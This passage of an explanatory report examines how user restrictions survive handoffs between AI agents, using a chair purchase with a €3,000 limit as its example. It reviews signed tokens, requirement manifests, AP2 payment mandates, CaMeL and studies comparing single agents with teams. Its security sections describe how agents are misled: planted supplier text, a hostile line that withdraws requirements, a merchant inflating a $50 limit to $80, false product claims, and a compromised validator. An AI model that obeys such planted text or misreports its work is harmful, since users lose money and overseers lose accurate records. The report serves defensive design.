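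Each handoff adds an entry with the agent's name, the time and a short summary of what the agent will do. The signature on each entry also covers the original authorisation and every earlier entry. If someone changes the second of four entries, the signatures on the second, third and fourth all fail. An agent can verify the chain offline with the issuer's public key and the current session's identifier. According to Dalugoda, this takes under two milliseconds for ten handoffs.

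HDP keeps the whole history in one token. In OAuth token exchange, a different standard, a central server swaps one access token for another. The new token can list who is acting on whose behalf, but the agents must be able to reach the server at each exchange.

In the first version, all entries are signed with the issuer's key, so a valid signature shows that the issuer's key signed the entry, not that the named agent wrote it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version. Verification also appears to miss the deletion of the last entry, because every remaining signature is still valid.

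HDP also cannot detect a misleading summary. If hidden text in a supplier's email leads the quotes agent to record "compared delivered prices" without comparing them, the entry will still have a valid signature. Privacy is another concern because the token is signed but not encrypted, so every agent that handles it can read the spending limit.

HDP does preserve the original instruction. If the token contains the office manager's own sentence, the payment agent receives it at the fourth handoff with proof that it has not changed, even though the agents have dropped the limit from their messages. But HDP only records what the manager authorised and leaves enforcement to other software. To stop the €3,120 payment, that software needs "no more than €3,000, including delivery" as a condition it can check. Signed requirement manifests and payment protocols such as AP2 are designed to provide such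 conditions.

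## Do signed requirements and a check on the final action keep the instruction intact?

A requirement manifest lists the user's requirements, each with a quotation from the request and a condition that code can check. Software signs the list at the start and checks the final action against it. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects the requirements as agents pass them on.

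### From a sentence to a condition

The orchestrator reads the request and writes one entry for each mandatory requirement. For the spending limit, the entry would quote "Spend no more than €3,000, including delivery" word for word and give the condition that the price of the chairs plus the delivery charge is at most 3,000. Chen and colleagues allow only conditions in which a value equals a number, or a value or sum is at most a number. These can be combined or modified with "and", "or", "not" and "if".

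Ordinary software then drops any entry whose quotation does not appear in the request or whose condition it can't parse. The quotation check keeps a model from inventing requirements. The software adds a task identifier and signs the list with a key that no model sees. When the manifest arrives, software checks the signature. If the check fails, the system stops before the next agent starts work.

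Once the last agent has proposed an action, software checks it against every condition. The €3,120 order fails because it exceeds the spending limit. The purchasing agent then gets one chance to correct the order. It receives its previous answer and the quoted condition that the answer violated, and might choose a cheaper supplier. If the new order also breaks a condition, the system buys nothing.

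This is close to the end-to-end check that Saltzer, Reed and Clark recommended for file transfers. But the software compares the payment with the orchestrator's list, not with the office manager's sentence.

### Results with a small model

Chen and colleagues wrote 48 artificial tasks about IT access, finance approvals and new vendors. In each, the agents had to choose values for three settings, such as whether to grant administrator rights, require a security review and open remote access for a vendor. The request contained two mandatory rules, preferences that conflicted with them, background sentences and a withdrawn draft rule as a decoy. Two worker agents proposed values, and a third agent, the merger, made the final decision. Each setting had only a few possible values, so a program could check with certainty whether a decision broke a rule.

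The main model, Qwen3-8B, is a small open model that ran every task under five conditions. The paper calls all five threats, though only three involve an attacker. The table compares manifests with a structured list of requirements that no software checked. Here, an unsafe commit is one that breaks either of the two mandatory rules.

| Condition | Unsafe, structured list | Unsafe, unsigned manifest | Unsafe, signed manifest | Correct, signed manifest |
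|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 43.8% |
| A model shortens the handoff | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 43.8% |
| An attacker alters a requirement in transit | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A false notice tells a worker that a rule has changed | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 45.8% |
| A false notice tells the merger that a rule is only advisory | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 43.8% |

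The paper's main result is that signed manifests cut unsafe commits from 69.4% to 9.0%, averaged over the three attacks. Much of this improvement came from catching a weak model's ordinary mistakes rather than from stopping attackers. With the structured list, the system already broke a rule in 56.2% of runs when nobody interfered, and the false notice to the merger did not raise that rate.

Catching mistakes did not lead to better decisions. Without interference, the system completed 43.8% of tasks correctly with the signed manifest, the same share as with the structured list. The signed manifest mostly turned wrong decisions into refusals, which made up 39.6% of those runs. For payments, a refusal is still better than a wrong decision, because a person can deal with a refused order more easily than with money that has left the account.

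The signature made a difference only when an attacker altered the message. In those cases, unsigned manifests led to unsafe commits in 79.2% of runs, because the software checked the final decision against the attacker's condition. Signed manifests led to none, which was guaranteed because any change to a signed text breaks the signature. But the system refused to act in 97.9% of the runs with signed manifests and completed no task correctly. An attacker who controls the connection can no longer change the order for chairs but can still block it. The recipient of an Assyrian letter with a broken envelope would have had a similar problem, because he would have known not to trust the letter but not what the king wanted.

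Rewording a signed manifest also breaks it, even when the agent is honest. In the test, the shortening model broke only 2.1% of signed manifests, but it had instructions to keep the format. A less careful summariser would probably break more.

In the original runs, the software used one shared secret key instead of true signatures. Chen and colleagues later repeated all 832 recorded checks with a separate signing key for each orchestrator, and every verdict stayed the same.

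### Code against an AI checker

Both the code and a language model checked each decision against the signed manifest, but the model's verdict had no effect on the run. Under the two false notices, the merger's first decision broke a rule 61 times. The code caught 78.7% of these violations and the model caught 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attacker, the code's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the model's.

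The code's misses came from manifests that lacked a rule or stated it wrongly, not from evaluating the conditions, which is simple arithmetic and logic. The AI checker worked from the same faulty manifests and also made mistakes of its own.

Chen and colleagues also tested an AI checker that worked from the structured list and could send a decision back once and then block it. Under attack, this system made unsafe commits 20.1 percentage points more often than the one with signed manifests, but nearly all of that gap came from messages altered in transit, which the AI checker could not recognise. In the other four conditions, its rate was 16.7 to 18.8%, not far above the 12.5 to 14.6% for signed manifests. Code-based checks might therefore help less than the 20.1-point gap suggests when all the agents run inside one trusted system.

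However, the AI checker raised token use by 51% over the structured list without a check, while the unsigned manifest with its code check raised it by 18%. Signed manifests raised it by 25%, but that figure includes the AI checker that ran alongside for comparison. The code check itself uses no tokens and finishes in microseconds. Most of the manifest's extra tokens come from repairs and from its length, since every later agent has to read it.

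The AI checker ran on the same small model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues did not try a stronger one. Their result is good evidence against letting a weak model supervise itself, but little evidence of how a leading model would compare with code as a checker.

### Models that needed less help

Two other open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-4-12b, attempted 36 of the tasks. Both were far more reliable than Qwen3-8B without any check, and the manifest then did some harm:

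| Model and handoff | Correct, no interference | Unsafe, no interference | Unsafe, altered in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, structured list | 97.2% | 2.8% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, signed manifest | 63.9% | 11.1% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b, structured list | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% |
| gemma-4-12b, signed manifest | 77.8% | 16.7% | 0% |

For gpt-oss-20b, most of the loss occurred when the orchestrator wrote the manifest. In 8 of the 36 tasks, it produced nothing usable. Software dropped every entry in five and could not read the output in the other three. This is partly a formatting problem that a designer could fix. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model would have failed the test run they had required of Qwen3-8B.

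More surprisingly, unsafe commits rose from one to four for gpt-oss-20b and from three to six for gemma-4-12b. A wrong manifest can cause unsafe commits because the software rejects a correct decision, and the agent then changes it until it satisfies the faulty condition. The numbers are small, so chance could explain part of the rise.

If a model already follows the user's rules, the reason to use a signed manifest is therefore to protect against tampering. In a trial with 12 tasks, GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, broke no rule with the structured list when nobody interfered, but it followed the attacker's version in 7 of 12 runs with altered messages. With signed manifests, it refused all 12. Chen and colleagues did not test any flagship models.

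### Mistakes before the signature

Suppose the orchestrator quotes the office manager's sentence correctly but writes the condition as "the price of the chairs is at most 3,000". The quotation appears in the request and the condition is well formed, so the software signs the entry. The signature preserves the mistaken condition until payment, so an order for €2,940 passes the final check and the delivery charge again takes the bill over the limit.

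To measure how much of the remaining risk came from such mistakes, Chen and colleagues replaced the orchestrator's list with a correct one. With Qwen3-8B, unsafe commits fell to zero in all five experimental conditions, and correct completions without interference rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. So every remaining unsafe commit in the main experiment came from the step that turned sentences into a list of conditions.

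The quotation filter did little to improve that step. Of 149 entries written without interference, it removed three for inexact quotations, and software removed another seven for invalid conditions. Of the remaining 139, 54 presented one of the user's preferences as a requirement. All 54 had genuine quotations, but the model had misjudged how much the user insisted on the preference.

An attacker can exploit the same step. Chen and colleagues added one hostile line to the end of the text the orchestrator read, withdrawing a requirement, rewriting it, or telling the orchestrator to leave it out. In the chair purchase, the line might be in a supplier's brochure that the office manager attached to the request. The filter doesn't help here, because the software looks for quotations in text that now includes the hostile line.

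| Model | Unsafe with signed manifest, no hostile line | With hostile line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In all three models, every unsafe commit under this attack came from a manifest that was already wrong when the software signed it. The structured list did no better, at 72 to 97%. The two models that had been most reliable without an attacker also followed the hostile line most often, perhaps because they stick more closely to whatever the request contains.

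### Checks on the manifest itself

Chen and colleagues proposed eight rules for the step before signing and tested a program that applies six of them. One rule counts an entry as mandatory only if its quotation contains a word of obligation, such as "must", "required", "only" or "never". Another catches missing requirements by blocking signing until every sentence in the request that contains such a word is covered by a valid entry.

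They applied the program to the recorded runs. They didn't need new runs because the program never edits a manifest and only lets a run continue as recorded or stops it. It blocked all 76 unsafe commits that the hostile line had caused across the three models, and all of them failed the rule about missing requirements. Telling the program which text came from the user and which from elsewhere changed none of its decisions.

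The program also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Of the 22 refusals with Qwen3-8B, 7 prevented an unsafe commit, 11 stopped runs that would have ended in refusal or failure anyway, and only 4 prevented a correct decision. None of the refusals with gemma-4-12b prevented a correct decision.

The perfect score against the attack is a best case, because Chen and colleagues took some of the program's word lists from the same templates as the hostile lines, and their attacker did not adapt. An attacker might get through by avoiding those words, or by getting the orchestrator to keep the original quotation and change only the number in the condition. Ordinary users may not use the listed words either. The office manager wrote "Spend no more than €3,000", which contains none of the four example words, so a practical list would have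 to be much longer and would presumably cause more needless refusals.

One of the untested rules is to show the user any requirement that authorises an irreversible action and ask for confirmation before signing. The office manager would probably notice that "including delivery" was missing from a list of five conditions, but might overlook it if this were the fortieth list that month.

### Permission worked out independently

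A requirement manifest makes the final check depend on the orchestrator, but Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a system whose final check depends on none of the agents. A supervisor passed each task to a researcher, then to a validator that approved or rejected the action, and finally to an executor that carried it out on an email database. Only the researcher and the validator ran on a language model.

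The executor acted only if it had a signed token from the validator, valid for one task and one use, and permission under a separate policy. It looked up that policy itself, regardless of what the validator had said.

Safin and colleagues then replaced the validator with a compromised version that approved everything and held the signing key. They gave the system 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. With neither check, all the unsafe actions went through. The token alone stopped none of them, because the validator could sign a valid token for each one. With only the policy, the system blocked every unsafe action, and adding the token changed nothing. With both checks on, the system still completed all the safe tasks.

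Tokens are still useful because an attacker without the key could not have forged one, though Safin and colleagues did not test that case. They ran this comparison of the two checks only once per task.

The policy blocked every unsafe action, but at first it copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so it could hardly fail. They therefore repeated the attack with a short handwritten list of which actions could touch which data, and again no unsafe action went through. However, the same team wrote both the tasks and the list, and the list matched the grading labels on all 60 tasks, whereas a real company's policy would have gaps.

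In another attack, the researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The validator approved no unsafe actions, but the forgery caused it to block 49.1% of legitimate ones. Adding an agent that removed such claims before they reached the validator reduced the share of legitimate actions blocked to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of unsafe actions, but the policy stopped them.

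A policy of this kind sets out what the company permits, and the office manager's request is usually narrower. If the company lets the purchasing agent spend up to €5,000 with approved suppliers, the policy would block a payment to a stranger's account but allow the €3,120 order, which only a record of this particular request can stop. The two checks miss different errors, so a system that pays bills has good reason to run both.

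### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies face the same problem on a larger scale, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed conditions to address it. Its April 2026 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific goods. A payment mandate shows the provider of the payment details that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a fingerprint of the same merchant-signed checkout, so nobody can move the payment to a different purchase.

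If the user is present, they see the finished order and approve it. If not, they approve an "open" mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum amount or a list of allowed sellers. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a specific order. The merchant and the payment provider must use ordinary code to check it against the conditions, and the user's approval screen must not involve a language model. The agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs, which is an advantage over a manifest that every agent in the chain can read.

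AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The conditions are supposed to limit the damage. That works only if someone writes the right conditions, and the specification doesn't specify how the agent finds out what the user wants. It also doesn't cover passing mandates from one shopping agent to another. In a chain like the office manager's, the instruction would have to arrive intact at the agent that drafts the mandate before AP2 could protect it.

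*Signed but Not Safe* found the same weakness in manifests. *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026) had pointed it out in the first version of AP2, noting that the protocol guarantees what an agent executes but does not constrain how the agent decides.

#### How $50 became $80

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to the current version and demonstrates the most serious ones. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50 and then leaves the agents to act unsupervised. A subagent is supposed to compare the draft mandate with the request and flag the amount if it is too high. But an update to its prompt has made it accept deviations that the circumstances seem to justify.

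To justify a higher limit, the merchant states in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range from $50 to $80 with no named payee. The shopping agent copies this into the mandate as a maximum of $80, with no restriction on who receives the money. The approval screen describes the purchase as one camera expected to cost $50 and presents the rest as headroom. The user approves, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the charge is within the signed limit.

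The attack works only if several things go wrong together, including the user approving a higher ceiling than they asked for. Aviv and colleagues also ran it on a system they had built, because no complete public AP2 system existed. The case still shows convincingly how a limit can grow before anyone signs it. They recommend that fixed software compare the ceiling with the user's own number, so that a merchant's text could supply a price but never justify raising the limit. The approval screen should also show the exact maximum and warn the user if there is no restriction on the payee.

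#### A purchase that breaks no condition

A merchant can also mislead the agent without changing the conditions. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) added a false sentence to a product listing. One example said that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and that the more expensive one was its successor. Because the sentence gives no order, training a model to ignore instructions in web pages does not cover it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. Across 17 Google models the rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, while GPT-5.5 followed the claim in 41.1% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%.

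Cruder attacks also worked. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in AP2's sample agents, text in a listing led the agent to look up another customer's payment methods in 90% of trials and to build a cart that didn't match the listing in 56%. Code can stop both attacks by tying each lookup to the logged-in customer and comparing every line of the cart with what the merchant displayed, as Louck and colleagues do.

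That comparison rejected none of the 68 carts in which a false claim had steered the choice. Each cart contained a real product at its displayed price, so there was no discrepancy to find.

For these cases, Louck and colleagues propose that the agent ask the user before it picks the more expensive of two matching products. All 68 carts would have triggered the question. So did 16 of 24 honest requests in which the more expensive product was the right choice. Those 16 had no stated budget. The other eight did, and under the rule a budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount. Louck and colleagues therefore recommend stating a budget to avoid needless questions, but this seems to prevent useful ones too. If a supplier's false claim moves the office from chairs at €2,400 to chairs at €2,900, the purchase stays under the €3,000 limit and the agent would not ask.

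Conditions also help only if someone fills them in. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present left them empty. Louck and colleagues applied the conditions from another sample agent to the results of their attacks. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a limit set at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated ones. But the limit did not stop 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because their total had not changed.

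### Instructions that code can check

Every rule in Chen and colleagues' tasks could be written as a condition, so their results don't show how well a manifest works with looser instructions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) judged that code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents, often just by validating the values an agent passes to a tool. Those requirements came from written policies, which tend to be more precise than what a busy person types into a chat window.

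The office manager's request contains instructions of both kinds:

| Instruction | What code can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve chairs | The quantity is 12 | Whether the listing describes the chairs accurately |
| At most €3,000, including delivery | Price plus delivery is at most 3,000 | Charges the supplier has not disclosed |
| Here by 14 March | The promised date is no later than 14 March | Whether the supplier keeps the promise |
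| Do not tell the suppliers the limit | No email to a supplier contains "3,000" | Hints such as "just under three thousand" |
| For the new meeting room | Very little | Whether the chairs suit the room |

The instruction to keep the limit secret also shows why a check on the final action is sometimes too late. By the time the purchasing agent pays, the quotes agent may have sent the figure to three suppliers, and the payment wouldn't show it. Software would have to inspect every outgoing email to catch the leak. *ActPlane* (2026), which presents a system that enforces such rules in a computer's operating system, notes that many policies concern the order of events or the flow of data, which a check on a single tool call can't detect. For example, software can enforce "Get three quotes before you buy" only with a record of what the agents did earlier.

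A manifest can still carry an instruction that code can't judge. The small language includes a condition that is always true, so the orchestrator could quote "for the new meeting room" and attach that condition to it. The software would then approve any chair, but the signature would protect the office manager's words, and a later agent or a person could read them and judge whether the chairs are suitable.

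Even the spending limit needs interpretation before it becomes a condition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that no direct check can show that a formal rule matches the sentence it came from, because the sentence may be ambiguous. For example, the office manager did not say whether the €3,000 includes value-added tax, so whoever writes the condition has to decide.

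## When is a single trusted agent the better courier?

An Assyrian envoy received his instructions directly from the court, knew the background, answered for the result and could make decisions when he arrived. A single AI agent that handles the chair purchase from start to finish has some of the same advantages.

A single agent gets the request directly from the office manager, so the words "including delivery" are still in its context when it pays. This holds only while the work fits in that context, because compaction can drop a restriction just as a handoff can.

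Accountability is easier in one respect with a single agent, because one record contains everything it read and did. An investigator doesn't have to work out which of four agents left out the delivery charge. But the company that runs the agent has to answer for the agent's mistakes, whereas a king could punish his envoy. The agent can also use its judgement on arrival, guided by the original request, though it may not recognise which decisions belong to the user.

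### The same amount of thinking

A team of agents usually reasons more than a single agent, and it may do better only for that reason. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave teams and single agents the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models on FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

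They tried five kinds of team. The sequential team was the most like the office manager's chain: a planner divided the question into steps, workers solved them in order, and a last agent put the answer together. In the other designs, agents solved subtasks in parallel, took different roles, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose. These are the average scores across all models and both tests for the single agent and three of the teams:

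| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Different roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the multi-agent systems could do much useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela report that at every larger budget, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best. They count two systems as tied if their confidence intervals overlap, which can hide a real difference. For example, on MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in a debate, 41.9% alone, and 45.5% alone with a prompt encouraging it to think longer.

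At 10,000 tokens, the debating and role-playing teams had nearly caught up, but the sequential team was still about four points behind. The results are therefore stronger evidence against passing work from one agent to the next than against using several agents.

Tran and Kiela also examined where Gemini 2.5 Flash went wrong on MuSiQue. The single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 questions, while the reverse was true on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped but often led it away from the question. In 23 of its 124 losses, the team wrote the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer.

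When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the words in the input text at random, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to what an agent finds on the web, hurt both systems but left the single agent ahead. The study did not cover tools or restrictions on what an agent may do.

### Delegating a web search

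In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool and questions that should be easy to divide. A typical question asked for the release years of five books. The other three sets of questions covered the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' growth rates and the launch years of products. Each of the four sets had one part about facts from before the models' training ended and another about more recent facts.

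A single agent could search the web itself. In the two delegated versions, an orchestrator without a search tool sent questions to subagents that had one, and it saw only their final answers. Under forced delegation it had to send every item to a subagent, and under optional delegation it could answer from memory. With four models, four sets of questions and two periods, there were 32 comparisons:

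| Set-up | Better than single agent | Tied | Worse | Accuracy, older facts | Accuracy, recent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | – | – | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 7 | 3 | 22 | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 10 | 1 | 21 | 77% | 66% |

Some of the 22 losses were only a point or two, so the averages are more informative than the count. On average, delegation did slightly worse than working alone on older facts and much worse on recent ones. The biggest drop was on recent growth rates, where GPT-5 scored 89% alone, 43% with optional delegation and 35% with forced delegation.

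There were exceptions in which delegation helped. Qwen3-30B, the weakest model when it worked alone, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons, by up to 25 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on recent growth rates rose from 68% to 73% under both kinds of delegation.

Many of the errors began when the orchestrator reworded the question. For example, a user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 had no information about the book and sent its subagent a question about Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song but not the novel. When GPT-5 delegated questions about recent books and specified the type of work, it was right only 4 to 6% of the time.

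Subagents also did not report their difficulties. When a website refused access, single agents got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 52 to 54% for the delegated versions. A single agent sees the refusal and can try elsewhere, but an orchestrator that hasn't been told about it may send the next subagent to the same page. When Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report such failures, GPT-5's scores on recent growth rates rose by eight or nine points, while gpt-oss-120b's fell by about as much.

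The search limits may explain part of the gap. The single agent had ten searches to divide among five books as it liked. The team could call up to ten subagents, which gave it more searches in total, but each subagent could make only two, even on a difficult title.

### When a long task wears down one agent

Five book titles take up little of an agent's context. On longer tasks, a single agent has to work with everything it has read, and its accuracy often falls. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the choice as a comparison of two losses. A single agent incurs an attention tax, which grows as its context fills. A chain gives each agent a fresh context but incurs a handoff tax whenever one agent leaves a note for the next.

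In their running example, an agent has to work through a ledger, one transaction at a time. Each step has a loss, and the chance of getting the whole ledger right is e raised to minus the sum of the losses. For small values, the loss is roughly the chance of failure. With Anchan and Sen's illustrative numbers, the single agent's loss at step t is

0.007 + 0.002t.

An agent that starts fresh from a note has a loss of 0.0105 on its first transaction, and the handoff adds another 0.02. If a new agent takes over after every transaction, each transaction after the first therefore has a loss of 0.0305. A single agent's loss per transaction exceeds that from the 12th transaction on, but because its earlier losses were smaller, the chain has a lower total loss only on ledgers of 22 transactions or more.

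Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, though. If h is the handoff tax and a is the extra loss that each step adds, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about

√(2h / a),

which here is √(0.04 / 0.002), or 4.5. These are the chances of a correct ledger under the model:

| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
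| 5 | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 30 | 32% | 41% | 59% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |

If a longer context did not reduce accuracy, *a* would be zero and no handoff would be worthwhile. Tran and Kiela's theory and Ao and colleagues' theorem about delegation both assume this ideal case.

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They made the ledgers harder by including transactions that referred to earlier ones only by number, so the notes had to carry the right amounts forward. As the single agent's context grew from under 2,000 tokens to more than 36,000, its failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% to 71%. A chain that switched to a new agent every five transactions got the final balance right on 64% of ledgers with 20 transactions, compared with 49% for the single agent. With 50 transactions the rates were 18% and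 4%, and with 100 they were 10% and 0%.

The researchers had calculated, using only measurements of single agents and single handoffs, that the chain would outperform a single agent at all three ledger lengths. They also predicted that its advantage would begin at about 10 transactions, but they tested no ledgers that short. Their estimate of the handoff tax was too imprecise to rule out zero, and a stronger model could probably handle a much longer ledger before a chain would help.

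Another of their tests is more relevant to restrictions. The same model solved arithmetic problems after reading up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and got about 6% of answers wrong with both the shortest and longest contexts. It had also been told, at the very beginning, to finish with the answer in a set format. It always did so when the context was short, but failed to in 25.5% of cases at the longest. In 47 of those 51 failures, the number itself was right. A spending limit that the user mentions once at the start of a long task could be missed in the same way. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction beside the question would help, but they didn't test it.

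Their model can also explain some large gains from using teams of agents. They cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which GPT-5 had to follow investors' transactions through long price tables. Experts divided the work so that each investor had separate agents, and ordinary code coordinated them. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 96.5%, while the cost rose by about 16%. Frameworks that devised their own division of labour gained at most 6.6 points at two to five times the cost. GPT-4o gained almost nothing even from the experts' design, presumably because it made too many mistakes on short inputs as well.

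### Cognition's argument and the replies

Software companies had argued over the same choice. In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan explained the argument in an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Suppose one subagent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird while another draws the bird. Each knows only what the main agent told it, so the background may look like Super Mario and the bird may look like it belongs in a different game.

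Yan also argued that whenever agents act, they make decisions the request didn't cover, such as what style to use or how to handle an unusual case. Two agents working at the same time will make some of these decisions differently, even if both received the full request. He recommended that agents work in sequence, each seeing everything the earlier ones did. Long tasks then overflow the context, so Cognition trained a separate model to select what to keep.

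A day after Cognition's post, Anthropic described its research system, in which a lead agent sends out several subagents to search in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 with a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic attributed much of the advantage to the extra tokens the team used, which is the effect Tran and Kiela tried to remove. The gain still matters to a customer who wants the most thorough answer and will pay for it.

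The two companies were describing different work. Anthropic's subagents mostly read, and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, points out that reading is easier to divide than writing. Two agents can both be useful reading different reports, but if they write parts of the same program, they have to make the parts fit together.

Financial analysis also seems to divide well among agents. According to Fortune (2025), a Google study found that a team with a central coordinator did 80% better than a single agent on such tasks, and agents working in parallel without a coordinator did 57% better. This appears to be the study by Kim and colleagues that Anchan and Sen cite, which also found losses of up to 70% on tasks that required planning a sequence of steps.

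The two companies' positions have since moved closer. In April 2026, Cognition announced that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that after Devin writes a piece of code, a second agent reviews it and finds two bugs on average, 58% of them severe. By design, the reviewer starts without the coder's history or the user's request, so it has a short context and checks things the coder assumed. The coder, which has the user's request, then decides which of the reviewer's objections to act on.

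Cognition also lets a managing Devin divide large projects among other Devins, because it found that an agent loses focus when it handles too much in one session. Cognition still rejects loose networks of agents that negotiate with each other. ZenML also reports that a small, fast model that could consult a stronger one was poor at judging when it needed to.

Anthropic now tells developers to start with one agent. Its *Building multi-agent systems* recommends using several when irrelevant material would crowd the context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, or when the parts need different tools or instructions. It warns that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on the same task, and often take longer overall despite working in parallel. In one Anthropic experiment, agents divided into planner, programmer, tester and reviewer used more tokens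 on coordination than on the work itself.

Both companies sell agents and report on their own products, so their figures deserve some caution. A figure of two bugs per review, for example, is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. But their advice fits the controlled experiments fairly well. Under it, the office manager would have one agent keep the original request, write to the suppliers and place the order. Other agents would look up suppliers or check the comparison, but would not be able to buy anything.

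### What would make the agent trustworthy

An agent that never hands off its task can still follow the wrong instructions. If a supplier's page contains planted text, that text reaches the same agent that knows the spending limit and can pay. A team can divide the work so that the agent reading suppliers' pages and emails doesn't know the limit and can't access the account. This protects the money only if the paying agent doesn't simply obey whatever the reading agent reports.

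A single agent also holds every secret in the task, and it can break restrictions even when it has them all in view, as single agents did in *Facts Without Rules*. If it fails, nobody else in the system has the information to notice. A vote among several copies of the agent would add little protection, because copies that have read the same planted text would probably make the same mistake.

CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead keeps untrusted text away from the part of the agent that plans. It uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. For the chairs, the program might get quotes from the approved suppliers, extract the price and delivery charge from each, discard any offer above €3,000 in total, and order the cheapest. The second model reads the suppliers'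 emails and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't use any tools.

Ordinary software then runs the program, labels every value with its origin and who may see it, and checks those labels against a policy before each action. If a supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the company's customer list, it may fool the second model, but the program has no step that sends the list. If the email supplies a new bank account, the policy can block payment to an account number that came from an email.

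As with signed mandates, the supplier can still lie about the facts, such as whether delivery is free. Someone also has to write the policies, and users would soon tire of approving every doubtful action. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That drop seems acceptable for an agent that can spend money.

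CaMeL protects against other people's instructions, but the agent must also respect the limits of its own authority. In September 2025, Yan said that agents did not reliably recognise when a decision was no longer theirs and they should ask a person. This was one developer's judgement, and he gave no failure rate. In the later *MasDrift* tests, single agents very rarely took an action the user had reserved, which suggests that current models mostly respect limits the user has spelled out. Yan was also concerned with unexpected situations that nobody has given the agent a rule for.

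A court relied on an envoy's character because it had little else to rely on once he had left. A company needs to rely less on its agent's character because it can restrict what the agent can do. It can fix the plan before the agent reads anything from outside, enforce the spending limit in software so that it holds even if the agent loses track of it after 60,000 tokens, and keep a record the agent can't edit. The company still has to rely on the agent's judgement within those limits, and it can assess that judgement only from how the agent has handled similar tasks, including how often it asked when it should have.

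### Three messages

These protections matter more for some messages than for others. Suppose the office manager sends three: a question about the price of a particular chair, the order for twelve chairs, and a request to negotiate a new office lease without revealing the highest rent the company would pay.

| Message | Speed | Cost | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a chair | One agent is faster; a team may catch up when there are many separate items | A team uses several times as many tokens for the same answer | Very little, if the agent has no access to private data or payments |
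| Order with a limit | One agent avoids waiting for handoffs; a check in code takes almost no time | One agent plus a code check is cheap | The agent has the limit, the suppliers' text and the power to pay |
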